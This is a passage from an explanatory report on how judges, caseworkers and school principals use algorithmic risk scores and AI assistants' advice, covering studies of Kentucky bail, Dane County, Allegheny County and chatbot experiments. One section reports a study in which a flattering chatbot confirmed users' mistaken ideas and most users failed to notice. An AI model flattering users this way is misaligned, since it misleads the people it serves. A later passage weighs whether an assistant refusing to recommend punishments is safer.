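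The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional, so some judges may have been responding to a level they had never asked about before. Albright checked this at the line between low and moderate risk, where the level changes but the recommendation doesn't. Being labelled "low" instead of "moderate" raised lenient decisions by 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 points after it. If the label had its full effect only when judges heard it, they were already hearing it in about 80 per cent of cases before the law (7.9 ÷ 9.9). Allowing for the other 20 per cent, Albright estimates that the recommendation raised lenient decisions near the threshold by 4.6 to 6.2 points, or 30 to 40 per cent.

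Misdemeanour defendants with no risk points provide another check. The share who avoided money bail rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66 per cent, even though any judge could see that they were low risk and hearing the word "low" should have made little difference.

This is good evidence that advice to do something has an effect beyond any information it contains. The main weakness is that Albright had less than three months of data from before the law, which makes the estimates for that period imprecise. The law was also about 150 pages long and changed other things, including whom the police could arrest for minor offences. Albright left out the cases affected by the arrest change.

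Albright cites two other studies that also suggest recommendations influence decisions. One used mistakes in calculating sentencing guidelines and found that judges' sentences moved with the mistaken recommendation. The other found that release from US immigration detention halved after the authorities removed release recommendations from their risk tool, although the scores changed at the same time.

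### Recommendations as cover

Albright's explanation is that a recommendation protects judges from blame. Everyone can see the mistake when a judge releases someone who then commits a violent crime, but if she sets bail that the defendant can't pay, nobody will find out whether he would have behaved. Because Kentucky's judges are elected, this difference gives them a reason to be harsh. A recommendation to release lets a judge say that she did what the legislature advised.

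In Albright's model, a judge sets money bail when the blame she expects for releasing the defendant is greater than the cost to her of detaining him:

chance of misconduct × blame > chance of detention × cost of detention

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a defendant has a 20 per cent chance of misconduct if released and a 50 per cent chance of staying in jail if the judge sets money bail. The judge puts the blame for a bad release at 10 and the harm of detaining someone at 3. She sets money bail because its expected harm (0.5 × 3 = 1.5) is lower than the expected blame from release (0.2 × 10 = 2). If the legislature then recommends release, and the blame for a bad release falls to 7, the expected blame falls to 1.4. That is below 1.5, so she releases him, even though she thinks he is as risky as before.

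If this is right, a harsh recommendation should also make leniency riskier for the judge. Albright mentions the district attorney in Milwaukee, who faced calls for removal after a man released on low bail went on to kill. Part of the complaint was that the bail didn't fit his risk assessment. Kentucky's law never recommended harshness, so the state offers no test of this part of the theory.

The sentencing of sex offenders in Virginia offers some indirect support for the idea that risk scores give judges cover. The tool could only lengthen these offenders' recommended sentences, and Stevenson and Doleac's draft found that judges gave longer sentences to people just above the threshold. Yet average sentences for sex offenders fell. One possible explanation is that a low score protected judges who wanted to be lenient but feared bad publicity.

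The Kentucky results fit Albright's theory, but they also fit simpler explanations. Some judges may have followed the recommendation because they respected the legislature or thought it had good reasons. The law also required judges to give a reason for rejecting it. "Flight risk" was enough, but even that small effort might matter in a phone call of a few minutes. Albright's data can't separate these motives. The distinction would matter for an AI assistant, because advice from a software company might give a judge much less protection than advice from a state legislature.

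### The racial difference in Kentucky

The 2024 version of Albright's paper includes an analysis by race that the main text of the 2025 version leaves out. The recommendation raised release without money bail by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants. Before the law, Black and white defendants with low or moderate scores had avoided money bail at similar rates. Afterwards, white defendants were about 10 points more likely to avoid it, although all of them had the same recommendation as the Black defendants.

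The racial difference in how often judges followed the recommendation arose mostly because judges who saw more Black defendants followed it less often for everybody, not because individual judges followed it less often for Black defendants than for white ones. When Albright's analysis allowed for judges responding differently to the law, the racial difference shrank by about 75 per cent and was no longer statistically significant. Each additional 10 points in the Black share of a judge's defendants went with a response to the law that was about 4 points smaller.

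In an invented example, one judge sees 95 white defendants and 5 Black ones, and follows the recommendation to release for 60 per cent of each group. Another sees 60 white and 40 Black defendants, and follows it for 30 per cent of each. Together they release 75 of 155 white defendants (48 per cent) and 15 of 45 Black defendants (33 per cent). This gap appears even though neither judge treats Black and white defendants differently, and a paired test of either judge would find no racial difference.

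A state that reminded judges to treat Black and white defendants alike would do little to close a gap that comes mostly from differences between counties. The gap can still do harm, and race may still be a cause. Judges in more diverse counties may, for example, expect more blame for releasing someone, or be harsher because of whom they usually see in court.

### Overrides in a large city's bail courts

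An override is valuable if the judge has important information that the tool lacks. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang tested how often this happens in the bail courts of a large mid-Atlantic city in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023). Judges there got a risk score and a recommendation to release or detain each defendant. They overrode 12 per cent of recommendations to release low-risk defendants and 54 per cent of recommendations to detain high-risk ones, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary, *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024).

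A judge who often overrides the tool may be making mistakes, or she may simply want to release more people than it recommends. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 70 of 100 defendants, they asked what would have happened if the court had released the 70 with the lowest scores instead. If the judge's 70 had more misconduct (missing court or being arrested for a new crime), she had chosen worse than the algorithm would have.

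Nobody can observe what detained defendants would have done if released, and this judge had jailed some of the 70 people with the lowest scores. But the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so similar defendants had come before more lenient judges. The researchers used the outcomes of those who were released to estimate what would have happened if the court had released everyone below a given score. This involves some extrapolation, but several ways of doing it gave similar results.

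On average, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher under the judges than under the algorithm, or about 15 per cent higher. Around 90 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70 per cent did no better than they would have by choosing overrides at random. The results were similar when the researchers counted only missed court dates, so differences in how often police arrest people are unlikely to explain them.

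The other 10 per cent of judges did better than the algorithm, in both accuracy and fairness. They had about the same politics and years of experience as their colleagues but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. They didn't override more or less often, and the defendants they did it for looked similar on paper. The difference seems to lie in how they used information that the algorithm didn't have:

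- In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and whether a defendant could afford bail. The others gave more weight to demographic factors such as race.
- The better judges more often ordered treatment or counselling as a condition of release, while the others relied more on money bail.
- The weaker judges put too much weight on facts that predicted little, such as an out-of-state address.
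- After a judge had dealt with someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, the weaker judges detained more of the low-risk defendants who came next. Their release rate fell by up to about 12 points. The better judges showed no such reaction.

The survey and these comparisons are only suggestive, since the two groups may differ in other ways. But the better judges show that an official and an algorithm together can outperform the algorithm alone. Banning overrides would lose what these judges add, but letting every judge override freely would keep the mistakes of the majority. To identify its best judges, a court would have to track how defendants behaved over many cases, because neither a judge's experience nor their number of overrides is a reliable guide.

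The study applies most clearly to bail, where the law in this city gave judges a narrow task. They had to release most people and minimise misconduct, and could not use bail to punish. Sentencing has other aims, so a judge who gives a lenient sentence to a nineteen-year-old with a high risk score hasn't necessarily made a mistake, even if the teenager reoffends.

### The tool's effect and the judge's

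These studies make it possible to separate what a tool would have done on its own from what judges did with their freedom to reject it:

| Outcome | If judges had followed every recommendation | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia: rise in the chance of incarceration for the young, relative to older defendants | 15 points | 4 points |
| Kentucky: rise in pretrial release | 37 points | 4 points |
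| Kentucky: Black defendants' disadvantage in avoiding money bail | 3.3 points | 9.3 points |
| Mid-Atlantic city: misconduct at the same release rate | Baseline | 2.4 points above baseline |

The middle column describes the tool, including where the state set its threshold. Following Virginia's tool would have been very hard on young defendants because it counted youth as a risk. In Kentucky, there would have been a racial gap of 3.3 points even if judges had always followed the tool, because Black defendants averaged 6.4 on the checklist and white defendants 5.3. The difference in scores came largely from missed court dates and earlier convictions, and uneven policing can inflate a person's record.

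The columns differ in the effect of judges' discretion, which protected young people in Virginia from most of what the tool recommended but accounts for about 6 of the 9.3 points of the racial gap in Kentucky. Making overrides harder would therefore probably have reduced the racial gap in Kentucky and sent more young people to prison in Virginia. Ho's racial finding is also about discretion, while the reoffending rates he compares reflect both the effect of jail and judges' choices about whom to send there.

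Kentucky later took some bail decisions away from judges by introducing a programme, between 2013 and 2017, that released certain defendants automatically. In a separate study, Albright (2025) found that the programme cut the time defendants spent in detention by 43 per cent. Missed court dates rose by 3.3 percentage points, and rearrests hardly changed. The programme stopped judges from being harsher than the rule, but it never required them to detain anyone.

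## How officials weigh machine advice, and whether review catches its errors

Most plans for using AI advice in punishment rely on an official to catch its mistakes. The best recent experiment, in which caseworkers got answers from a chatbot, suggests that people accept many wrong answers because they can't tell which ones are wrong. Review seems to work better when the official has information that the machine lacks.

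### Counting the errors that remain

In an invented example, a principal decides 1,000 cases, each with two possible outcomes, one of them right. She gets 150 wrong on her own, while an assistant gets 100 wrong. When she reviews its advice, she accepts 60 of its 100 errors and corrects the other 40, but she also rejects 45 correct recommendations.

| Who decides | Errors |
|---|---|
| The principal alone | 150 |
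| The assistant alone | 100 |
| The principal with the assistant's advice | 60 + 45 = 105 |

The advice helps her a lot, but her review introduces more errors than it removes. If she had rejected only 30 correct recommendations, 90 errors would have remained, fewer than either she or the machine would have made alone. A district that counted only the 40 mistakes she caught would think her review was working well.

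Real punishment decisions seldom have a known correct answer, but a district can still count some clear errors, such as a sanction that the code doesn't allow or a suspension based on a factual mistake.

### Telling the patterns apart

A principal who accepts bad advice may trust machines too much, but there are other explanations, and they call for different remedies.

| Pattern | What the official does | What would reveal it |
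|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | Gives machine advice more weight than it deserves | Officials who get wrong advice at random make more errors than those who get none, and follow it more than the same advice from a person |
| Anchoring | Moves towards a number that she has just seen | Her sentence changes with a number that she knows is arbitrary |
| Selective adherence | Follows advice more readily when it fits her beliefs about a group | She follows identical advice more often for one group than for another |
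| Distrust of algorithms | Rejects good advice because a machine gave it | She rejects correct advice more often when told it came from a machine than from a person |

An official's rate of agreement with the assistant isn't enough to distinguish these patterns. An official who agrees 90 per cent of the time may be careless, or may be reviewing an assistant that is right 90 per cent of the time.

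Asking officials how much they trust the assistant isn't a good test either. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, had people discuss a donation with a chatbot, discuss it with another person, or not discuss it at all. Participants rated the chatbots as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but donations didn't differ between the groups.

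### Caseworkers who couldn't spot a bad chatbot

In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) asked 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles non-profits to each answer 45 multiple-choice questions about who qualifies for food stamps and what applicants must report. Caseworkers have to apply complicated rules to individual cases, as a principal does with a discipline code, though they don't punish anyone. A control group of 31 got no advice, and the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion with every question. The researchers chose in advance which suggestions would be wrong, so they could compare chatbots of different quality.

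| Share of the chatbot's suggestions that were right | Caseworkers' average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 49 per cent |
| 53 to 73 per cent | 57 per cent |
| 80 to 93 per cent | 73 per cent |
| 96 to 100 per cent | 76 per cent |

Even a mediocre chatbot helped caseworkers on average, but its wrong suggestions made them much less accurate. Gosciak and colleagues looked at the 35 questions on which some caseworkers had seen a wrong suggestion. Without advice, caseworkers got 38 per cent of these right, and a wrong suggestion lowered that by 18 percentage points. On easy questions, which most people could answer unaided, a wrong suggestion cut accuracy by about two-thirds, though only four of the 35 questions were easy. Years of experience made little difference to accuracy.

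The caseworkers also rejected a lot of good advice. Even when the chatbot was always right, they answered only 65 per cent of the hard questions correctly. Gosciak and colleagues plausibly attribute this to a lack of trust, but they didn't test whether caseworkers would have believed the same suggestions from a colleague.

The caseworkers may have followed too much bad advice and too little good advice because they couldn't tell the two apart. They said they followed about 70 per cent of suggestions, and the rate didn't vary significantly with the chatbot's quality. Their estimates of its accuracy barely correlated with its actual accuracy (0.04). Someone who follows 70 per cent of suggestions regardless of quality will accept most of the wrong ones and reject nearly a third of the right ones.

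The experiment probably overstates the benefits of advice, because the researchers had picked the best suggestions and nobody had to write a prompt. It may also understate people's ability to catch errors, because the caseworkers couldn't look anything up. Over a third of them failed a difficult attention check, but officials with heavy caseloads get distracted too.

The way a chatbot presents itself may also matter. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) tested community health workers, who accepted more than half of the wrong advice they got on clear-cut cases. With a version called ASHA-Friend-Bot (ASHAs are India's community health workers), they accepted 90 per cent of the wrong advice. With one called Health-Dept-Bot, they accepted only 9.1 per cent of the wrong advice and 90 per cent of the right advice. The difference is large, but one answer in eleven would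 give 9.1 per cent, so that figure may rest on very few answers.

### A number on the screen

An assistant that recommends "nine months" gives the judge a number as well as an opinion, and numbers can influence people who have good reason to ignore them. Englich, Mussweiler and Strack showed this with German legal professionals in *Playing Dice With Criminal Sentences* (2006). In one of their experiments, participants read about a shoplifter and set the prosecutor's demand in months by throwing a pair of dice, which the researchers had loaded to total either 3 or 9. Participants who threw a 3 gave an average sentence of about 5.3 months, compared with about 7.8 months for those who threw a 9.

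The dice contained no information about the case, so the difference of 2.5 months can't come from respect for anyone's expertise. In another experiment, the prosecutor's demand influenced participants even though they knew it was random. The Decision Lab's *Does Anchoring Work In The Courtroom?* describes that case, in which the shoplifter had been caught for the twelfth time.

The samples were small and the cases hypothetical, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. But the results suggest that telling a judge to treat a recommended number with caution won't remove its influence. They also suggest that anchoring and automation bias need different tests. If a judge gives nine months after an assistant recommends nine, she may be trusting the assistant or just starting from the number. To find out which, researchers could show some judges the same number and tell them it was random.

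A risk score can also change which aims an official cares about. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (2021), Green and Chen had 2,140 members of the public make simulated decisions about pretrial release or government loans. The scores made participants' predictions more accurate but changed how much weight participants gave to risk. In the pretrial task, they became more sensitive to increases in risk, which raised the racial disparity in detention by 1.9 per cent. In the loan task, they became more cautious, which reduced the aid they gave by 8.3 per cent.

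These were ordinary people, and judges may be better at keeping other aims in mind. Virginia's judges did so when they were more lenient with young defendants than the risk tool recommended. Still, a court that checked only whether a score improved predictions would miss this effect.

### Advice that fits what the official already thinks

An official may follow advice mainly because she agrees with it. *'Just like I thought'* tested Dutch police officers with a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system. The officers trusted and followed its recommendations when these matched their own professional judgement. Explaining the recommendations had no effect on their trust. An officer who follows advice this way will catch some of the machine's errors, but a fair recommendation won't correct her own bias.

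Officials who favour advice that matches their own judgement will also favour advice that matches their stereotypes about a group, which is called selective adherence. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested for this in three Dutch experiments, reported in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023). Participants saw a prediction of how well a teacher would perform, along with other evidence that contradicted it.

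- The first experiment, with 605 people, compared a prediction from an algorithm with the same prediction from a human expert. People didn't follow the algorithm more, so there was no sign of automation bias in this sense.
- The second, with 904 people, also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher came from a negatively stereotyped minority. It made no significant difference whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert.
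- The third, with 1,345 civil servants, again found no automation bias, and it found no selective adherence either.

The civil servants took part soon after a national scandal in which Dutch authorities, relying partly on an algorithm, wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suspect that the scandal made them more alert to discrimination. They may be right, but this is a guess made after seeing the results. The evidence for selective adherence is therefore weaker among officials than among the public, and we don't know whether the civil servants' caution lasted.

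These results don't conflict with those from the Los Angeles caseworkers. Gosciak and colleagues compared wrong advice with no advice, while Alon-Barkat and Busuioc compared an algorithm's advice with a person's. People could be too willing to follow any advice without preferring a machine's to a person's.

Selective adherence could create a disparity even if the assistant were unbiased. Suppose the 1,000 pupils in the earlier example belong to two groups of 500, and every error is a recommendation to suspend a pupil unnecessarily. The assistant makes 50 errors in each group, but the principal accepts 45 in group A and only 15 in group B.

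| Unnecessary suspensions | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| The principal alone | 75 | 75 |
| Assistant's errors that she accepts | 45 | 15 |
| Correct advice that she rejects | 22 | 23 |
| The principal with the assistant's advice | 67 | 38 |

Total errors fall from 150 to 105, and both groups are better off. But group A now gets nearly twice as many unnecessary suspensions as group B, whereas before they got the same number. A paired test of the assistant would not reveal a problem.

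An assistant can make this worse by agreeing with whatever the official says. *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, 2025) compared two chatbots that helped novices solve problems. One tended to confirm users' mistaken ideas and the other corrected them. People who used the flattering one relied more on unhelpful answers and did worse, but 71 per cent of participants didn't notice the flattery. They rated the two chatbots as equally helpful and reliable. A principal who types "He's always been trouble, so I'm thinking five days" might similarly mistake the assistant's agreement for an independent opinion.

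### The Dane County trial

The best field experiment on a judge's use of machine advice took place in Dane County, Wisconsin. At a defendant's first hearing, the judge chose between cash bail and a signature bond, which lets the defendant go without paying a deposit. In randomly selected cases, the judge received the defendant's scores on the Public Safety Assessment and a recommendation based on them.

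*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) found that the judge agreed with the recommendation 5.6 percentage points more often after seeing it. The standard error was 2 points, so the true effect was probably between about 2 and 10 points. Without the recommendations, the judge decided differently from them in slightly more than 30 per cent of cases, so the judge still rejected about a quarter after seeing them. The judge's error rate didn't change.

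Measuring errors raised the same problem as in the mid-Atlantic bail courts, since nobody can see how people would have behaved under a more lenient decision. Random assignment solves part of it. Imagine 1,000 cases with the score and 1,000 without, again with invented numbers:

| | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, then rearrested | 100 | 95 |
| Signature bond, not rearrested | 600 | 595 |
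| Cash bail | 300 | 310 |

Cases were randomly assigned to get a score or not, so both groups should contain about the same number of people who would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond. In the group with scores, five fewer of these people got a signature bond, so five more must have got cash bail unnecessarily. The score prevented five mistaken releases and caused five unnecessary demands for cash, leaving the total number of errors unchanged. The researchers could work this out without knowing who those defendants were.

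The judge often disagreed with the score, but not simply out of distrust. In those cases, the score's recommendation tended to be harsher than the judge's decision, and always following the score would have led to more unnecessary cash bail. Ben-Michael and colleagues also estimated that a language model deciding alone would have classified defendants less accurately than the judge.

An earlier analysis of the trial, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2023) by Imai and colleagues, found that the score had little effect on racial differences in the judge's decisions. It found only suggestive evidence that the score widened an existing gap between men and women, apparently by encouraging harsher decisions for high-risk men.

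The trial may also understate how a judge would respond if every file included a score. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) models a judge who pays more attention to recommendations when a larger share of cases have them. A judge might also apply what they learn from the scored cases to the others, which would make the two sets look more alike. Ben-Michael and colleagues limited this problem by studying only first arrests.

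Their results are fairly typical. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed the research on risk tools and concluded that the tools have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions. But most of the tools they reviewed give only a score and perhaps a one-line recommendation. An assistant can argue for its advice and answer objections, so it may influence judges more.

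### Where workers caught the machine's mistakes

The strongest evidence in favour of human review comes from child welfare in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. When someone phones to report possible abuse or neglect, a call worker decides whether to open an investigation. The county gives the worker a score from 1 to 20, which an algorithm calculates from public records.

In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues studied four years of these decisions. If the county had followed the algorithm alone, the gap between the shares of Black and white children it investigated would have been 20 percentage points, but the workers' decisions reduced it to 9. In interviews, the workers said they considered the whole situation and made allowances for what the score got wrong.

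The smaller gap is an improvement if Black families scored higher because of where they lived or how often they used public services. But workers could also have narrowed the gap by missing children who needed help, so it doesn't prove that they made better decisions. The comparison also depends on which scores the researchers assumed would lead to an investigation, because the score alone never determined whether a family was investigated.

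A computer fault in the same county tested this more directly, because for a time the system displayed some miscalculated scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova reported in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) that workers were less likely to follow a recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even if they needed a supervisor's approval to reject it. The workers hadn't been told about the fault, so they must have noticed that some scores didn't fit the case.

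*Overriding (In)justice* (Riley, 2024) contrasts these findings with research on bail and sentencing, where overrides have often hurt Black defendants. A likely reason for the workers' success is that they had heard the phone call and could look at the family's records themselves. The Los Angeles caseworkers had only the question and the chatbot's suggestion.

If so, the same principal may review well in one case and poorly in another. If she has spoken to the boy and his teacher, she may notice that the recommendation is based on something that didn't happen. A district official who decides the appeal from an AI-written report is much less likely to notice.

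### Deciding before seeing the advice

A simple remedy is to make the official write down a decision before the assistant shows its own. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo and colleagues (2024) asked participants to judge whether defendants were guilty. Wrong advice reduced accuracy, particularly when it came before people had made their own judgement. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) found something similar in *To Trust or to Think*, an experiment with 199 people making decisions about food. Designs that forced people to think for themselves, including one that asked for an initial answer, reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did, but people liked the most effective designs least.

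This remedy should also weaken anchoring, because the official chooses a number before she sees another one. It also leaves a record, so the district can see if a principal often moves from "detention" to "suspension" after reading the advice, but only for one group of pupils. But an official who has committed to an answer may then look for confirmation, as the Dutch police officers did, and ignore a correction she needed. She may also stop writing honest first answers if they slow her down.

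### Giving reasons

Many systems require an official to explain her decision only when she rejects the advice, which makes agreeing less work than disagreeing. In the example of the 1,000 cases, such a rule might discourage the principal from rejecting correct recommendations, but also from correcting errors. Requiring a reason for agreement as well would at least make the effort equal. The reasons would have to mention facts of the case, because an official can write "I agree with the assistant" without thinking. No study seems to have tested this directly among officials who impose punishments.

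Riley's research shows how officials can avoid a duty to give reasons. She interviewed 74 people who worked in or around pretrial services, most of them in Virginia, and visited eight sites. Virginia's pretrial officers interview defendants in jail and calculate their risk scores. They must give written reasons for any formal override of the tool's recommendation, but many acknowledged influencing the result less visibly, for example through the facts they entered.

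One item is whether the defendant has a job, which officers are trained to define as at least 20 hours' work a week. An officer told Riley that he didn't care whether the work was on the books, as long as it filled the person's time. That seems sensible, but a stricter colleague could give the same defendant a higher score, and neither would have to explain an override. Discretion has again moved from the recommendation to the facts behind it. A duty to give reasons would therefore have to cover doubtful entries as well as the final decision.

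### Showing uncertainty

An assistant could also warn officials when it might be wrong, but this helps only if its warnings pick out its mistakes. Suppose it marks 200 of the 1,000 cases as uncertain. If 70 of its 100 errors are among them, the principal can concentrate on those cases and will find an error in about one in three. If only 20 are among them, the marked cases are no more likely to be wrong than the rest, and the warnings waste her time.

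Gosciak and colleagues are cautious about this remedy. They cite research in which warnings had limited effects, and note that warnings can also make people doubt correct advice. Confidence scores may not help when the person and the machine tend to make the same mistakes. They suggest quoting the relevant rule word for word, so that people can check it themselves, but hadn't yet tested whether this improves accuracy.

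Confidence is also harder to define for punishments than for predictions. If a tool gives defendants a 20 per cent chance of missing court, researchers can check how many of them miss it. No later event shows whether a three-day suspension was right, so "80 per cent confident" might mean only that the assistant would give the same answer again. Showing the principal that ten repeats of her question produced four detentions and six suspensions would be more honest.

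### Training

A large trial in Pakistan shows that training can change how judges use an assistant. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, studied JudgeGPT, a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4 models and linked to Pakistani statutes and judgments. They randomly divided 1,559 trial judges into three groups:

| Group | Judges | JudgeGPT | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted training | 1,197 | Yes | How to use the tool and check its answers |
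| General training | 180 | Yes | Technology and law in general |
| Control | 182 | No | Technology and law in general |

The targeted course had six 90-minute online sessions, with assignments in which judges practised checking citations and sources. Judges who took it used the tool about four times as much as those who had access but only general training. They also asked for more help improving and summarising text, and asked fewer open-ended legal questions, whose answers are harder to check.

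Court records suggest that this made the courts more productive without obvious harm. A district with median exposure to judges who had access and targeted training resolved about 1,848 more cases a year, an increase of 6.3 per cent. Appeals fell slightly. The researchers found little evidence that gender or religious bias in the language of judgments changed.

None of this shows that the judges got better at rejecting wrong advice. Most wrong answers from JudgeGPT would never lead to an appeal, and a well-written judgment can contain a bad decision. The judges used the tool mainly for research and drafting, and the trial didn't test sentencing advice.

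There is little reason to expect officials to learn this skill just by using a chatbot. The Los Angeles caseworkers' agreement with suggestions didn't change significantly over 45 questions, though nobody told them which answers had been wrong. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), an experiment on searching for information, people who trusted the chatbot more were less accurate when its first answer was wrong, while digital literacy helped.

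A better course would give officials practice files in which some recommendations are wrong, then show them which errors they missed and which correct recommendations they rejected. Trainers could use clear errors, such as a penalty above the legal maximum or a reason that contradicts a witness's testimony. If the officials then did better on a new set of files than colleagues who hadn't taken the course, a court or school would have some evidence that its safeguard works.

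## Arguments for and against letting an assistant name a punishment

People disagree about what punishment is for and who is entitled to impose it, so better evidence about errors and bias wouldn't by itself settle whether an assistant should name a punishment. Philosophers and lawyers have mostly discussed judges and sentencing software, not principals and chatbots, and they often ask whether a machine may decide the punishment. An assistant only advises, so an objection that rules out automatic suspensions may have little force against a suggestion the principal can ignore.

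There are four main arguments for letting an assistant recommend punishments. Each starts from a premise that most people would accept, but also depends on a more doubtful one.

| Argument | What most people would accept | The premise that carries it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Officials punish similar cases differently | Bringing their decisions closer together would make them fairer |
| Correction | Officials and assistants both make mistakes and have biases | One assistant's faults are easier to find and fix than those of thousands of officials |
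| Milder responses | Tired officials fall back on familiar punishments | An assistant can't suggest something milder unless it may also name a punishment |
| Unaided judgement | The official has to decide somehow | Without a recommendation, she must decide alone |

### Would more consistent punishments be fairer?

The best-known case for consistency is *Noise* (2021), a book by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein. "Noise" is their word for unwanted variation in judgements that ought to agree, such as the sentences that different judges would give the same burglar. They distinguish it from a shared error, which pushes the average judgement in one direction, and show how the two combine:

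average squared error = (shared error)² + (noise)²

If the shared error stays the same, any reduction in noise makes decisions more accurate. An assistant might reduce noise, since language models have varied less than judges in some tests, but it could also change the shared error.

Suppose the right punishment for swearing is one day of in-school suspension, and five principals give 0, 0, 1, 2 and 2 days. Their average is exactly right, and their average squared error is 0.8. An assistant then persuades all five to give two days. The noise disappears, but everyone is now wrong by a day, so the average squared error rises to 1. (The numbers are invented.)

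The philosopher Jesper Ryberg raises a related problem in *Sentencing Disparity and Artificial Intelligence*. Retributivists believe that offenders should suffer in proportion to the wrong they did. Ryberg argues that if disparity seems unfair because it violates this principle, making judges' sentences more uniform isn't necessarily desirable. In the example, two pupils got more than they deserved before the advice and all five did afterwards, so it would be odd for a retributivist to call the change an improvement.

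Equal treatment may still matter for its own sake. If a boy is sent home for saying a word that got his classmate a detention, he has a reasonable complaint, even if nobody knows the right penalty. But he is usually comparing himself with pupils at his own school, where one principal can treat them alike without an assistant.

According to *Artificial Intelligence and Sentencing*, the legal theorist Vincent Chiao would compare computers with existing practice, not with an ideal that no court has achieved. The chapter replies that we need some idea of the ideal to know whether a change is an improvement. Chiao's standard is enough for some faults, because we don't need a complete theory of punishment to see that fewer illegal penalties, or a smaller effect of race, would be better. But if principals suspend students for one day for swearing and the assistant recommends two, we can't say which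 is better without some view of what swearing deserves or what suspension achieves.

### One assistant in every school

An auditor can use paired tests to find an assistant's biases, and the developer can then correct them for every school at once. Correcting a thousand principals would take much longer. Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, similarly argues in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) that government officials are unlikely to become fairer overnight, whereas reforming a machine can reduce bias centrally.

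This works only if someone checks the assistant and the company doesn't change it afterwards. The Nation (2026), in a hostile feature on AI in the courts, objects that companies keep their systems closed and can alter them in secret, so nobody can examine the reasoning on appeal. A paired test still works on closed software because it needs only the assistant's answers. The secrecy is a more serious problem for a pupil who wants to know why the assistant recommended three days in his case.

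If nobody finds a fault, every school that uses the assistant gets it. In an invented example, 1,000 schools each deal with 20 swearing incidents a year:

| | Schools affected | Unnecessary suspensions |
|---|---|---|
| No assistant: 50 harsh principals | 50 | 8 in each affected school, 400 in total |
| Shared assistant: one error in every 50 cases | Potentially all 1,000 | Less than one per school on average, 400 in total |

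The totals are the same, so repetition doesn't automatically mean more harm. But a district that compares its schools would probably notice the 50 harsh principals, whereas no school would stand out if they all used the same faulty assistant. Moving to another school wouldn't help a pupil. If his parents appeal and the district officer asks the same assistant, she may get the same wrong answer and mistake it for a second opinion.

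Once an auditor finds the fault, though, one correction could prevent all 400 suspensions a year. The argument from correction therefore holds only for an assistant that someone keeps testing. This argument and the worry about repeated error apply even when the assistant only advises, because officials accept many, but not all, wrong suggestions.

### Milder responses, and the alternative to a recommendation

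Principals overlook milder responses. In the Southern district that Lee and colleagues studied, administrators hardly ever used restitution or restorative discipline. An assistant could easily remind a tired principal that the student might apologise, or that someone could mediate between the student and the teacher.

The assistant doesn't need to name a punishment to do that. A district could also let it suggest only something milder than what the principal has in mind. In Kentucky, recommending leniency changed decisions, although white defendants benefited more than Black defendants. One risk is that principals will add the suggested measures to their own response instead of replacing it. A principal who would only have talked to the boy might now also arrange a behaviour contract and a meeting with his parents.

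One argument for letting an assistant name a punishment is that officials' unaided judgement is flawed. Bracanovic (2026), in *Sentencing algorithms and equal consideration of interests*, argues that the common belief that humans are better at sentencing may be unfounded. Even if it is, it doesn't follow that a machine would do better. Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, criticise arguments that infer that machines would decide better from the fact that people decide badly, because decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations.

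A more practical answer is that the principal has alternatives to a recommendation. She can read the discipline code, ask a colleague or get information from an assistant that doesn't name a punishment. A fair comparison would be between a recommendation and the best of these, but most experiments compare advice with no advice.

If a school's assistant refuses to recommend a punishment, the principal may paste the case into a general chatbot, where the district has no record of the question and no control over the answer. There seem to be no figures on how often this happens. If it's common, letting the school's assistant recommend a punishment within limits could be safer than having it refuse.

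### Blame from someone who can hear the reply

The arguments against recommendations also depend on premises that people might dispute:

| Argument | What most people would accept | The premise that carries it |
|---|---|---|
| Answerability | Whoever blames a person should listen to the answer and be answerable too | Taking an assistant's advice prevents the official from doing this |
| One-sided information | A fair punishment depends on both sides of the story | The assistant knows only what the accuser's side typed |
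| Repeated error | Any assistant will sometimes be wrong | The same error everywhere is worse than different errors in different schools |
| Shifted responsibility | People who feel less responsible take less care | A recommendation makes officials feel less responsible |
| Childhood | Children are usually less to blame than adults and more able to change | Judging how much less requires knowing the individual child |

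The philosopher R. A. Duff has developed the best-known theory behind the first of these. In *Penal Coercion and the Apology Ritual*, he describes a criminal trial as a way of calling someone to account. The court asks the defendant to answer a charge, and it acts legitimately only if he has a fair chance to do so. By convicting him, the court tells him that he did wrong. It then punishes him to persuade him to recognise this and make amends.

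Duff argues that punishment must be communication and not merely expression. A person can express anger without needing a reply, whereas communication seeks a response. Duff also points out that a court can only try to bring an offender to apologize, since nothing it does to him can count as his own apology.

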